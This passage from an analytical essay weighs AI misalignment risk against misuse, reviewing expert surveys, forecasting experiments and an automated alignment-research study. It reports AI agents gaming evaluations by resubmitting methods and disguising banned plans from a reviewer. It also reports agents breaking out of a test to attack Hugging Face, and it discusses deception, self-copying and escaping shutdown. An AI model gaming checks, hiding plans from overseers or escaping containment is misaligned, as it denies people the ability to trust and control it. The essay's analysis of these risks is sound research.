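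An optimist can accept the same update on alignment and still estimate a lower risk. The incidents did little damage, investigators could read much of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI shut the responsible models down. Early failures like these give developers time to improve. If these considerations lower the probability of the fourth premise from 65% to 40% and that of the fifth from 40% to 20%, the final estimate is 4.3%.

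The incidents can therefore support either 14% or 4.3%, depending on whether people learn from them. If the optimists are right, similar failures should become rarer as models become more capable, including in situations the models don't recognise as tests. Anthropic's newer models behaved better, but they recognised their test as a simulation, so their results can't yet show whether the optimists are right.

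### Whether more research would reduce the risk

The best recent evidence that alignment research can make progress comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026). In the study, AI agents worked on ten known problems, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model for about half an hour at a time. The agents could see one another's results during runs of up to 48 hours.

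Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed on several tests. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for the final checks also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

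The agents did not solve the problems. In some follow-up runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed only about a quarter of the gap. But the agents did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On the seven problems the researchers chose, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is unfair to the researchers, because they got one attempt each, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150.

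It was also cheap. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the computers that trained the models. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, so $960 would pay one of them for less than a day.

It is much less certain how far this transfers to stronger systems. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The version that Anthropic released after full training scored 72%. The result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of automated audit that produced the score. Success across a small difference in capability is also weak evidence about whether people can align an AI far more capable than themselves.

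Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can work only on failures that people can already measure. Some dangerous failures may be too rare to show up in tests, or may appear only after days of independent work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that, even if no AI sabotages the work, automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then release a misaligned system because they were confident that they had aligned it.

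The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these they resubmitted a method in the hope of a luckier score, and in a few they tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating affected the reported methods, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, whereas a scheming AI would.

The value of such research therefore depends on how much of the risk comes from failures that researchers can measure. Suppose the research eliminates half of the risk from measurable failures and none of the rest. If measurable failures account for a fifth of the total risk, Carlsmith's original 5% estimate falls to 4.5%. If they account for four-fifths, it falls to 3%. MIRI would expect something like the first case or worse, because it thinks the decisive failures appear only when AI can take over.

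People at the 2026 summit broadly agreed that AI safety lacks skilled workers more than it lacks money. But only 15% of those asked named technical safety research among the areas that most needed more resources, and many preferred policy and advocacy. Cheap automated researchers could ease the shortage of workers studying failures that already have good tests. People would still have to discover the other failures and work out how to test for them.

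## A survey in which 272 experts ranked 24 AI risks

Forecasters of engineered epidemics and of AI takeovers have mostly answered different questions, which makes their figures hard to compare. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries the same question about each of 24 kinds of AI risk. The list includes fraud and sexual humiliation as well as AI that pursues its own goals. This is probably the closest anyone has come to directly comparing teenage misuse with the alignment problem, but the study's main ranking doesn't measure expected harm.

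### Three rounds and one scale

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see what the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to the most famous person on the panel. The first round took place in September 2025, and the two later rounds followed in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, so 125 people rated misalignment and 93 rated fraud.

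Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, publishes the full scale. It describes each level for ten types of harm, four of which matter most here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Malicious content | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
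| 1. Negligible | at most minor injuries | under $10,000 | at most moderately offensive | at most a contained leak of basic data |
| 2. Minor | severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | harmful falsehoods that affect thousands | data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | targeted harassment of thousands | data on up to 1 million people |
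| 4. Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | large coordinated attacks, mass radicalisation | data on more than 1 million people |
| 5. Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | a breakdown of truth and trust, such as civil war | a total surveillance state |

Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no precautions specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

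Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year period because it is short enough for experts to rely on visible trends and long enough for AI to improve greatly. This period suits fraud, which happens every day, better than misalignment, because most of the danger from misaligned AI would come later. The experts also answered before the break-ins of 2026, and one wrote that AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals.

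### The leading risks

Under business as usual, the experts on average put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, the chance stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
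| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | at most 3.44 | about 17% | 9% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | at most 3.44 | 5–18% | 5–10% |

The ranges for fraud are inferred from other results. Fraud was not among the five most severe risks, so its mean severity was at most 3.44. It was also not among the five risks whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% with mitigations, so its chance with mitigations was at most 10%. The four largest falls in that chance were between 8 and 10 percentage points, and fraud was not among them, so its chance fell by at most 8 points. Its chance without mitigations was therefore at most 18%.

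"Weapons and cyberattacks" means people using AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The order at the top means very little, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The 95% range is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks.

On these figures, misaligned AI is at most about twice as likely as fraud to cause a catastrophe once mitigations are in place. That is strange if fraud means scams and fake nudes and misalignment means losing control of the world. Part of the explanation is that the survey's categories don't closely match teenage misuse and the alignment problem. Fraud includes "creating humiliating or sexual imagery", but also plagiarism and impersonating company executives. Child sexual abuse material comes under toxic content, so a fake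 nude of a fourteen-year-old could go in either category. A teenager who hacks a company with a chatbot's help would come under weapons and cyberattacks, along with national programmes for autonomous weapons.

Misalignment is also spread over several categories. One expert cited Adam Raine's suicide as evidence about competitive dynamics, reasoning that companies compete for users by building chatbots that tell people what they want to hear. The scale's definition of a catastrophe is the other part of the explanation.

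### Why mean severity is not expected harm

To calculate mean severity, the researchers multiply the number of each level by its probability and add up the results. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example in which experts assign 20% to level 1, 30% to level 2, 30% to level 3, 15% to level 4 and 5% to level 5:

0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55

The numbers 1 to 5 are ranks rather than amounts of harm, so this formula only resembles the one for expected harm. The step from level 4 to level 5 counts as much as the step from level 1 to level 2, although the first may mean hundreds of thousands of extra deaths and the second some broken bones.

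A risk that is certain to kill 10 people (level 3) has the same mean severity, 3, as one with an even chance of doing nothing (level 1) or killing a million people (level 5). The expected deaths are 10 for the first and 500,000 for the second.

The same thing happens in MIT FutureTech's example. Suppose level 3 means 10 deaths, level 4 means 10,000 and level 5 means a million, with none at the lower levels. The expected number of deaths is then

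(0.3 × 10) + (0.15 × 10,000) + (0.05 × 1,000,000) = 51,503

and 97% of it comes from the level that got only 5% of the points. A ranking by expected harm would therefore follow the chance of catastrophe much more closely than the mean severity.

It would also change the published order. The top five includes false information but not misalignment, although the experts gave misalignment a higher chance of catastrophe (about 17%, compared with 12.8%). Weapons and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity, but their chances of catastrophe differ by 4.4 percentage points. If every catastrophe killed a million people, that difference would equal 44,000 expected deaths.

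One expert described an extreme case in a comment on the welfare of AI systems, another of the 24 risks. The expert was more than 99.999% sure that this risk amounts to nothing, but thought that if it does not, AI systems might suffer far more than all the animals ever kept in factory farms. Those beliefs give a mean severity of almost exactly 1, the lowest possible score, but an expected harm that could be enormous.

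Mean severity gives a rough idea of the typical outcome the experts had in mind, and a few extreme answers distort it less than they would an estimate of expected deaths. But it leaves out most of the tail risk, which is the main reason to rank misalignment above everyday misuse.

### What the scale counts as a catastrophe

If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to use the level of the most severe one rather than add them together. A risk that kills 50 people, costs $50 million and exposes thousands to targeted harassment is therefore at level 3, the same as a risk that does only one of those things.

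Within a single type of harm, small losses of money can add up to a catastrophe, but small humiliations can't. A loss of $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, and one expert wrote that AI scams had already passed that rate. At $1,000 per victim, it would take 20 million victims a year, though most people wouldn't call a $1,000 loss a catastrophe. Targeted harassment stays at level 3 whether it affects 2,000 people or a million, unless an expert counts it as a violation of privacy or civil rights.

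The survey's ten types of harm don't include mental illness, which makes up most of the estimated burden of fake sexual images. The round estimate for eleven countries, equivalent to 1,200 early deaths, would be at level 4 if counted as deaths, but the same harm is at level 3 when counted as harassment.

The scale also implies odd exchange rates between money and lives. At the top of level 3, roughly 100 deaths correspond to $100 million, or $1 million per death. At the top of level 4, a million deaths correspond to $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that value, the $100 billion loss that makes a fraud catastrophic is as bad as 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the number needed to reach level 5. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions of a level may not be equivalent, and suggest that a permanent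 authoritarian regime, also at level 5, might be closer in harm to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Making the levels more consistent would have made a long survey harder. The researchers tested the scale on six experts and raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. This left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one expert asked where to put them.

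The biggest problem for this comparison is that level 5 has no upper limit. A million deaths and the extinction of eight billion people get the same score. Suppose that 1% of the catastrophes behind misalignment's 17% were extinctions. They alone would add

0.17 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 13.6 million expected deaths

over five years, compared with 170,000 if every catastrophe killed exactly a million people. The implied chance of extinction, 0.17% in five years, is close to what the 2022 tournament's experts gave when their 3% is spread evenly to 2100.

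The scale can also overstate the harm to health if the experts were mostly thinking of financial losses. At a million deaths per catastrophe and 50 healthy years per death, the 17% works out to 1.7 million life-years lost a year, about three times the worldwide guess of 560,000 for fake sexual images. But if fewer than about a third of these catastrophes involved mass death and the rest only cost money, the fake images would do more damage to health. The survey can't settle this because it recorded how bad an outcome the experts expected but not which type of harm they had in mind.

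### Who answered, and how much they agreed

People who worry about AI are more likely to complete a three-round survey about it. The researchers invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other respondents came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the results.

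If every expert overestimated every probability by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same. It is a more serious problem if some experts overestimate more than others, and the survey's design makes this likely because mostly different specialists rated each risk. If people who study misalignment are more easily alarmed than people who study fraud, some of the difference between the ratings for those two risks comes from who rated them.

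The experts also had no measured record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists in AI risk often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. They compared the survey's answers with those on forecasting platforms and found that they agreed to within a factor of ten, but a 10% estimate would pass that check even if the right answer were 1%.

Another comparison suggests that the estimates of catastrophe reflect financial losses as well as deaths. The biosecurity experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, or about 1.5% over five years. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is fourteen times as high, even though the death threshold for a catastrophe is ten times higher in this survey. War and other weapons could explain some of the gap, as could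 comparing a mean from this survey with a median from the other. But one expert in this survey wrote that cyberattacks already cost more than the catastrophic threshold every year, which suggests that the 21% partly describes losses that are already happening.

It isn't clear how much of that harm AI adds. Another expert, writing about AI that works worse for some groups than for others, asked whether the survey meant total harm or harm compared with a world without AI. The question asked only how likely each level of harm was to occur "from" a risk, so an expert who counted all scams that use AI would give a much higher answer than one who counted only scams that AI made possible.

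Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks that have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe into one overall probability, because nobody asked the experts for a joint probability and the risks are probably correlated. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they always happened together, it would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, says they aren't claiming these things will definitely happen, only that experts think they deserve attention now (Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*).

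The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. The experts broadly agreed that typical harm would be around level 3, but differed sharply on the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks such as misalignment that have no past catastrophes to count. If nine experts give a 1% chance and the tenth gives 80%, their average is 8.9%. That is almost the same as if all ten had said 9%, the published figure for misalignment with mitigations.

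The comments on misalignment fall roughly into two camps. Some experts argued that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm comes from human values built into it. Others expected that by 2030 AI systems would do software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and thought this would let a misaligned system mount a sustained attack on critical infrastructure. A third view was that many narrow systems would each be slightly misaligned and do moderate damage. More rounds of the survey probably wouldn't get these experts to agree, because they disagree about what kind of thing an AI system is.

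### Severity and concern

The survey also asked all 272 experts, whatever their field, to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. If every expert had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance.

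Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came 8th in this list but 20th in severity. Many people would put Adam Raine's death in this category. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the two rankings may differ because experts are swayed by prominent stories about risks outside their own field, or because they care about something the severity scale doesn't capture.

The second explanation looks at least partly right. The scale does not measure loneliness or the slow loss of a person's own judgement. One expert chose overreliance because it grows unnoticed and is hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. That is a reason to act early even if the harm by 2030 is small, and the same argument applies to misalignment.

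AI Impacts asked a similar question in its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who judged how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion was second, at 79%. Dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people were both at 73%. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were badly set was not in the top five, nor was it among the Delphi panel's top five concerns.

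These rankings are hard to reconcile with expected harm. The median researcher in the same AI Impacts survey gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, and 5% of eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths. Few of them can have believed that false information would do more damage than that, unless they thought it could bring down civilisation by itself. More likely, most people don't take "deserves concern" to mean expected harm, and think a harm that is already visible deserves more concern than a 5% chance of catastrophe, even if the 5% chance is far worse on average. People who rank by concern and people who rank by expected harm can therefore agree on every probability and still rank teenage misuse and the alignment problem in opposite orders.

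### What the mitigations scenario leaves out

With mitigations, the chance of catastrophe from misalignment fell by 8 percentage points. This was one of the four largest falls, but high risks have more room to fall. In proportion, the falls were mostly similar, at about 47% for misalignment, 44% for dangerous capabilities, 43% for weapons and 39% for power centralisation, so the 8-point fall doesn't show that misalignment is unusually tractable.

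The similarity could also come from habit, since an expert who thinks that precautions help somewhat may subtract a round number whatever the risk. One panelist suspected this when comparing the two scenarios for overreliance, and asked how much bias contributed to a shift of 5 or 10 points.

The experts also had to decide for themselves what the mitigations were. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of them short to avoid steering the answers, and accept that different people may have imagined different policies. Among those who commented on misalignment, one expected pragmatic measures to reduce the risk by only "a relatively small amount". Another expected a large reduction, but much of it would come from slowing down AI progress and forcing companies to improve their internal security, which many governments would not consider pragmatic.

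Saeri and colleagues say they did not measure how tractable each risk is or which mitigations would work. They also did not ask what the mitigations would cost, so an expert could have given the same answer with very different costs in mind. If every catastrophe killed a million people, 8 points would be worth 80,000 expected deaths over five years. At a total cost of $8 billion, that would be $100,000 per death prevented, which is cheap for a rich country. At $800 billion, it would be $10 million, about the most that American regulators would normally pay.

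## An experiment with sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people with opposed views on AI to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed. This was more demanding than the Delphi survey, in which experts read one another's reasons but did not have to argue. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither side persuaded the other. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

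The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on the main dispute. Most of these questions had to have an answer by 2030.

### Who took part and what they did

In the institute's 2022 tournament, all eleven sceptics had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the institute expected each of them to give a figure above 10%. It started looking for them with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study. The institute picked the two groups because they disagreed, so we can't use the gap between them to infer how opinion is spread among experts in general.

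In the experiment, "existential catastrophe" meant that humanity went extinct or that, for at least a million years, its population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. A disaster that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors recovered.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Sceptics read essays arguing for taking AI risk seriously, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes together. The exercise produced about 250 ideas. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four questions.

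At the end, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did. This is moderate evidence against the common suspicion that sceptics have never heard the case for concern. But summarising an argument is a fairly low standard of understanding, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

### How much an answer is worth

A good crux must have a real chance of going either way, and the answer must matter. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. Her estimate would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, because they average out to her present view:

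(0.35 × 28%) + (0.65 × 15.7%) = 20%

On average the answer would move her by (0.35 × 8) + (0.65 × 4.3), or about 5.6 percentage points. But counting points would make the sceptics' changes of mind look negligible, since a move from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk and is still only a tenth of a point. The researchers therefore used a logarithmic measure. The following formula for a person's uncertainty reproduces their published figures:

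H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This measure of uncertainty is zero when the person is certain and highest when they give a probability of 50%. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's uncertainty is 0.2173 now and would average 0.2128 after she learned the answer to the crux, so the crux is worth 0.0045. Learning the truth about 2100 would remove all 0.2173. The crux is worth about 2% of that, roughly as much as the questions that ranked highest for the worried group.

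### How far each side moved

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, narrowing the gap by about a fifth. Six of the eleven worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. The experiment may not explain all of this change, because three of those six cited the reaction of politicians and the public to GPT-4, which had just come out, as a reason. One of the three halved an estimate of 60%, partly for this reason. The sceptics moved in both directions.

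People's views usually change little in projects of this kind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars what had happened to their beliefs in similar collaborations. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their mind, 24% reported no change, and 41% said the question was too complicated for a yes or no answer.

The ranking of the two problems depends less on whether someone is a sceptic or a worried expert than on how extreme a sceptic they are. If a catastrophe killed all eight billion people, the median sceptic's 0.12% would mean 9.6 million expected deaths by 2100, or about 125,000 a year. At 50 healthy years each, that is 6.2 million life-years a year, eleven times the rough worldwide guess for fake sexual images. At the lowest sceptic's final estimate of 0.0001%, the expected burden would be about a hundredth of that from the fake images. Several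 sceptics would not have called themselves relaxed about the risk, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### The question that mattered most

The best short-term crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can acquire resources, escape deactivation outside the laboratory, and plan how to copy themselves without help. This was the most useful question for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a worried participant.

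Even so, it would close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who was worried, put it at 22.9%. (Both names are aliases.)

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the evaluator finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

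The researchers combined the two chances into one of about 22%. A plain average of the last two gaps is then

(0.22 × 30.3) + (0.78 × 19.2) = 21.6 points

or about one point less than now. Their logarithmic measure gives a reduction of 5.35%.

If the evaluator found the abilities, Yael would become much more worried and Blake's view would barely change, so they would disagree more than before. The expected agreement comes from the more likely case, in which nobody has found the abilities by 2030 and Yael becomes slightly less worried. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if the abilities were found, but gave that only a 1% chance of happening.

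These are the medians for some of the other questions. Each figure may come from a different person, so the rows don't average out the way Alice's numbers do.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: worried / sceptics | Worried group's risk if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
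| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Most people who have studied it closely accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| American economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The sceptics' numbers hardly move partly because they start so low. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 1%, because a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%. The study also tested each question separately. Several surprises in a row might change people's minds far more than the sum of these small effects, but nobody asked the participants about that.

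### What the two sides agreed on

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%. The groups also nearly agreed on the total danger over a thousand years. The table gives the median chance of at least one very bad outcome, meaning extinction, the loss of half the human population, or a collapse in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

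| Period | Worried | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The worried group expects the danger sooner than the sceptics do. I would not rely on any forecast for the year 2900, and many participants felt the same about their own. But in the first row, which covers very bad outcomes in general, the two groups differ by a factor of less than five before 2100, compared with more than a hundred for existential catastrophe. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study thought the focus on extinction was misleading, because he considered extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome of some kind.

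The same survey separated misuse from misalignment, which makes it useful for ranking them. The worried group's median probabilities of extinction by 2100 were 12% for an AI causing it intentionally, 3% for an AI causing it by accident, and 0.5% for people using AI to cause it. The sceptics' medians were 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%. Misuse therefore makes up about 3% of the extinction risk for the worried group and about half of it for the sceptics. The sceptics also gave misuse a 4% chance of causing a collapse in well-being by 2100, twice the worried group's figure. These questions concern misuse on a far larger scale than teenagers' use of nudify apps. Still, worried participants have a very strong reason to put misaligned AI ahead of misuse, while sceptics have little reason to do so.

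### Burden of proof and trust in arguments

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts the premises of those debates into definitions, facts, causes and morals. In this experiment, the sceptics and the worried experts still disagreed mostly about causes, especially about what to assume when evidence is lacking.

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They argued that humanity has never gone extinct, that killing everyone is hard, and that many things would have to go wrong in a short time for it to happen. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and thought humanity would survive only if many things went right. Each side treated its own starting point as the default and waited for the other to refute it.

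*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, gives an example that shows how both groups' estimates can be reasonable. Suppose you know that one side of a die has a star and that three other sides might have one. The chance of rolling a star is 1 in 6 if you count only the star you know about, and 4 in 6 if you also count the three possible ones. Looking at those three sides would bring the two figures together, but more argument would not. The sceptics' estimates resemble the first figure and the worried group's resemble the second, although neither group described its method this way.

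The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the worried group's median estimate from 25% to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged. The sceptics wanted demonstrations because they had seen many plausible chains of reasoning turn out wrong. One compared the worried group's scenarios to the panic over the Y2K computer bug. The worried group thought it would be dangerous to wait for a demonstration if the first convincing one was the catastrophe itself.

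The groups also differ in whom they trust. Each group's most valuable short-term question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the worried group would be greatly reassured, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not react at all. Learning the answer would therefore be expected to push the groups further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues think people defer mostly because they assume that respected colleagues have learned something new. Loyalty could produce the same pattern, and the study can't distinguish the two explanations.

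### How fast AI will change the world

The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The median sceptic said 2450, and three sceptics said never. The groups differed this much even though both expected AI to surpass people at nearly all mental work this century.

The sceptics gave a 20% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% in the worried group. To explain the delay, the sceptics pointed to self-driving cars, where the last few difficult cases have taken years. They expected the same of many jobs and thought that robots would lag well behind software. The worried group replied that an AI doesn't need robots if it can get people to act for it, and that AI which does AI research will shorten every later step.

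The worried group gave a 43% chance that world output will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Seeing whether that growth happened would not be enough to make them agree about the risk from AI, because participants also disagreed about what it would mean. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, while eight thought it would make it less likely because an AI that makes everyone rich is evidently under some control.

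The more recent *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the institute's standing panel of AI experts, at first gave 23% as the probability of a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. After criticism, the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fits best. An expert who was sure of slower progress could still answer 23% if they expected some colleagues to disagree.

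### The "normal technology" view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for trusting society to cope. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI may matter as much as electricity did, but they expect its effects to take decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products, and people and institutions then have to reorganise their work around them. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and retrained the workers, which took about forty years.

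On this view, slowness also makes AI safer, because nobody gives an untested system control of anything important. An AI that misinterprets its instructions should therefore fail first where failure does little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, and they prefer resilience, meaning defences that work whatever goes wrong, to keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They also want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model. A chatbot that writes a polite business email has no way to detect that the sender will add a fraudulent link, but an email filter can catch the link.

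That advice fits fraud better than fake sexual images, because a request to undress a classmate in a photo is recognisable as harmful without any other context.

The Hugging Face attack is the most direct objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misalignment. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test inside OpenAI, so the attack did not depend on hospitals or banks adopting them. Slow adoption protects customers, but it protects much less against a system that its developer runs internally at full strength. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that they expect a society to learn from early failures of this size.

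A second objection is that an AI may deceive people by behaving well until it has a chance to misbehave. Gradual trust works if an AI that behaves well in minor jobs will also behave well in major ones, and a deceptive AI may not. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can study like any other. Whether they are right depends on how often researchers can catch a model deceiving them while the stakes are low.

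The experiment suggests that people can have faith in society without expecting new laws. The worried group gave an 80% chance that the United States will require tests of AI systems before release by 2030, and the sceptics gave 10%. The median person in each group said that such a law would not change their estimate of the risk. Sceptics mostly expected engineers to notice and fix problems, with or without a law.

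### Where the cruxes stand in late 2026

The main crux is still open, but the break-ins of 2026 are relevant to it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came close to acquiring resources when they took over one of OpenAI's research clusters, but they did not show that they could escape deactivation. The crux is hard to settle partly because "escape" could mean very different things. An AI that rents a new server whenever somebody shuts down the old one is much easier to build than one that can hide in other people's secured computers.

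Another crux was whether developers would disable an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it sought power. The listed examples of power-seeking include an AI hacking on its own initiative and taking large amounts of computing power. OpenAI's shutdown in July 2026 may already have resolved this crux, since it seems to qualify, though a strict judge could object that the agents were in a hacking test to begin with, or that stopping work on a model is not the same as disabling it. If the shutdown counts, the medians from 2023 imply a risk of about 30% for the worried group and 0.2% for the sceptics. The gap in percentage points would then be wider than when the study began, but the ratio between the two estimates would have fallen from 250 to 150.

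Track records don't yet favour either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress on at least one question. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

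Forecasters do revise their views when they get a concrete result, as they did after the laboratory trial with novices. In a forum discussion titled *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive says that superforecasters and specialists have so far been "relatively aligned" on the biological and cyber risks of AI. These are mainly misuse risks, and researchers can test parts of them with volunteers and practice networks. Nobody has found a comparable test for whether an AI more capable than people would try to take control.

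## Cost-benefit calculations, with and without future generations

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on preventing possible deaths. Before a transport department puts up a crash barrier, for example, it multiplies the number of deaths the barrier should prevent by a value per life and compares the result with the cost. Several researchers have applied this method to catastrophes, including those caused by AI. They have to estimate how much spending would reduce the risk, which forecasters rarely do.

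### A catastrophe budget for the United States

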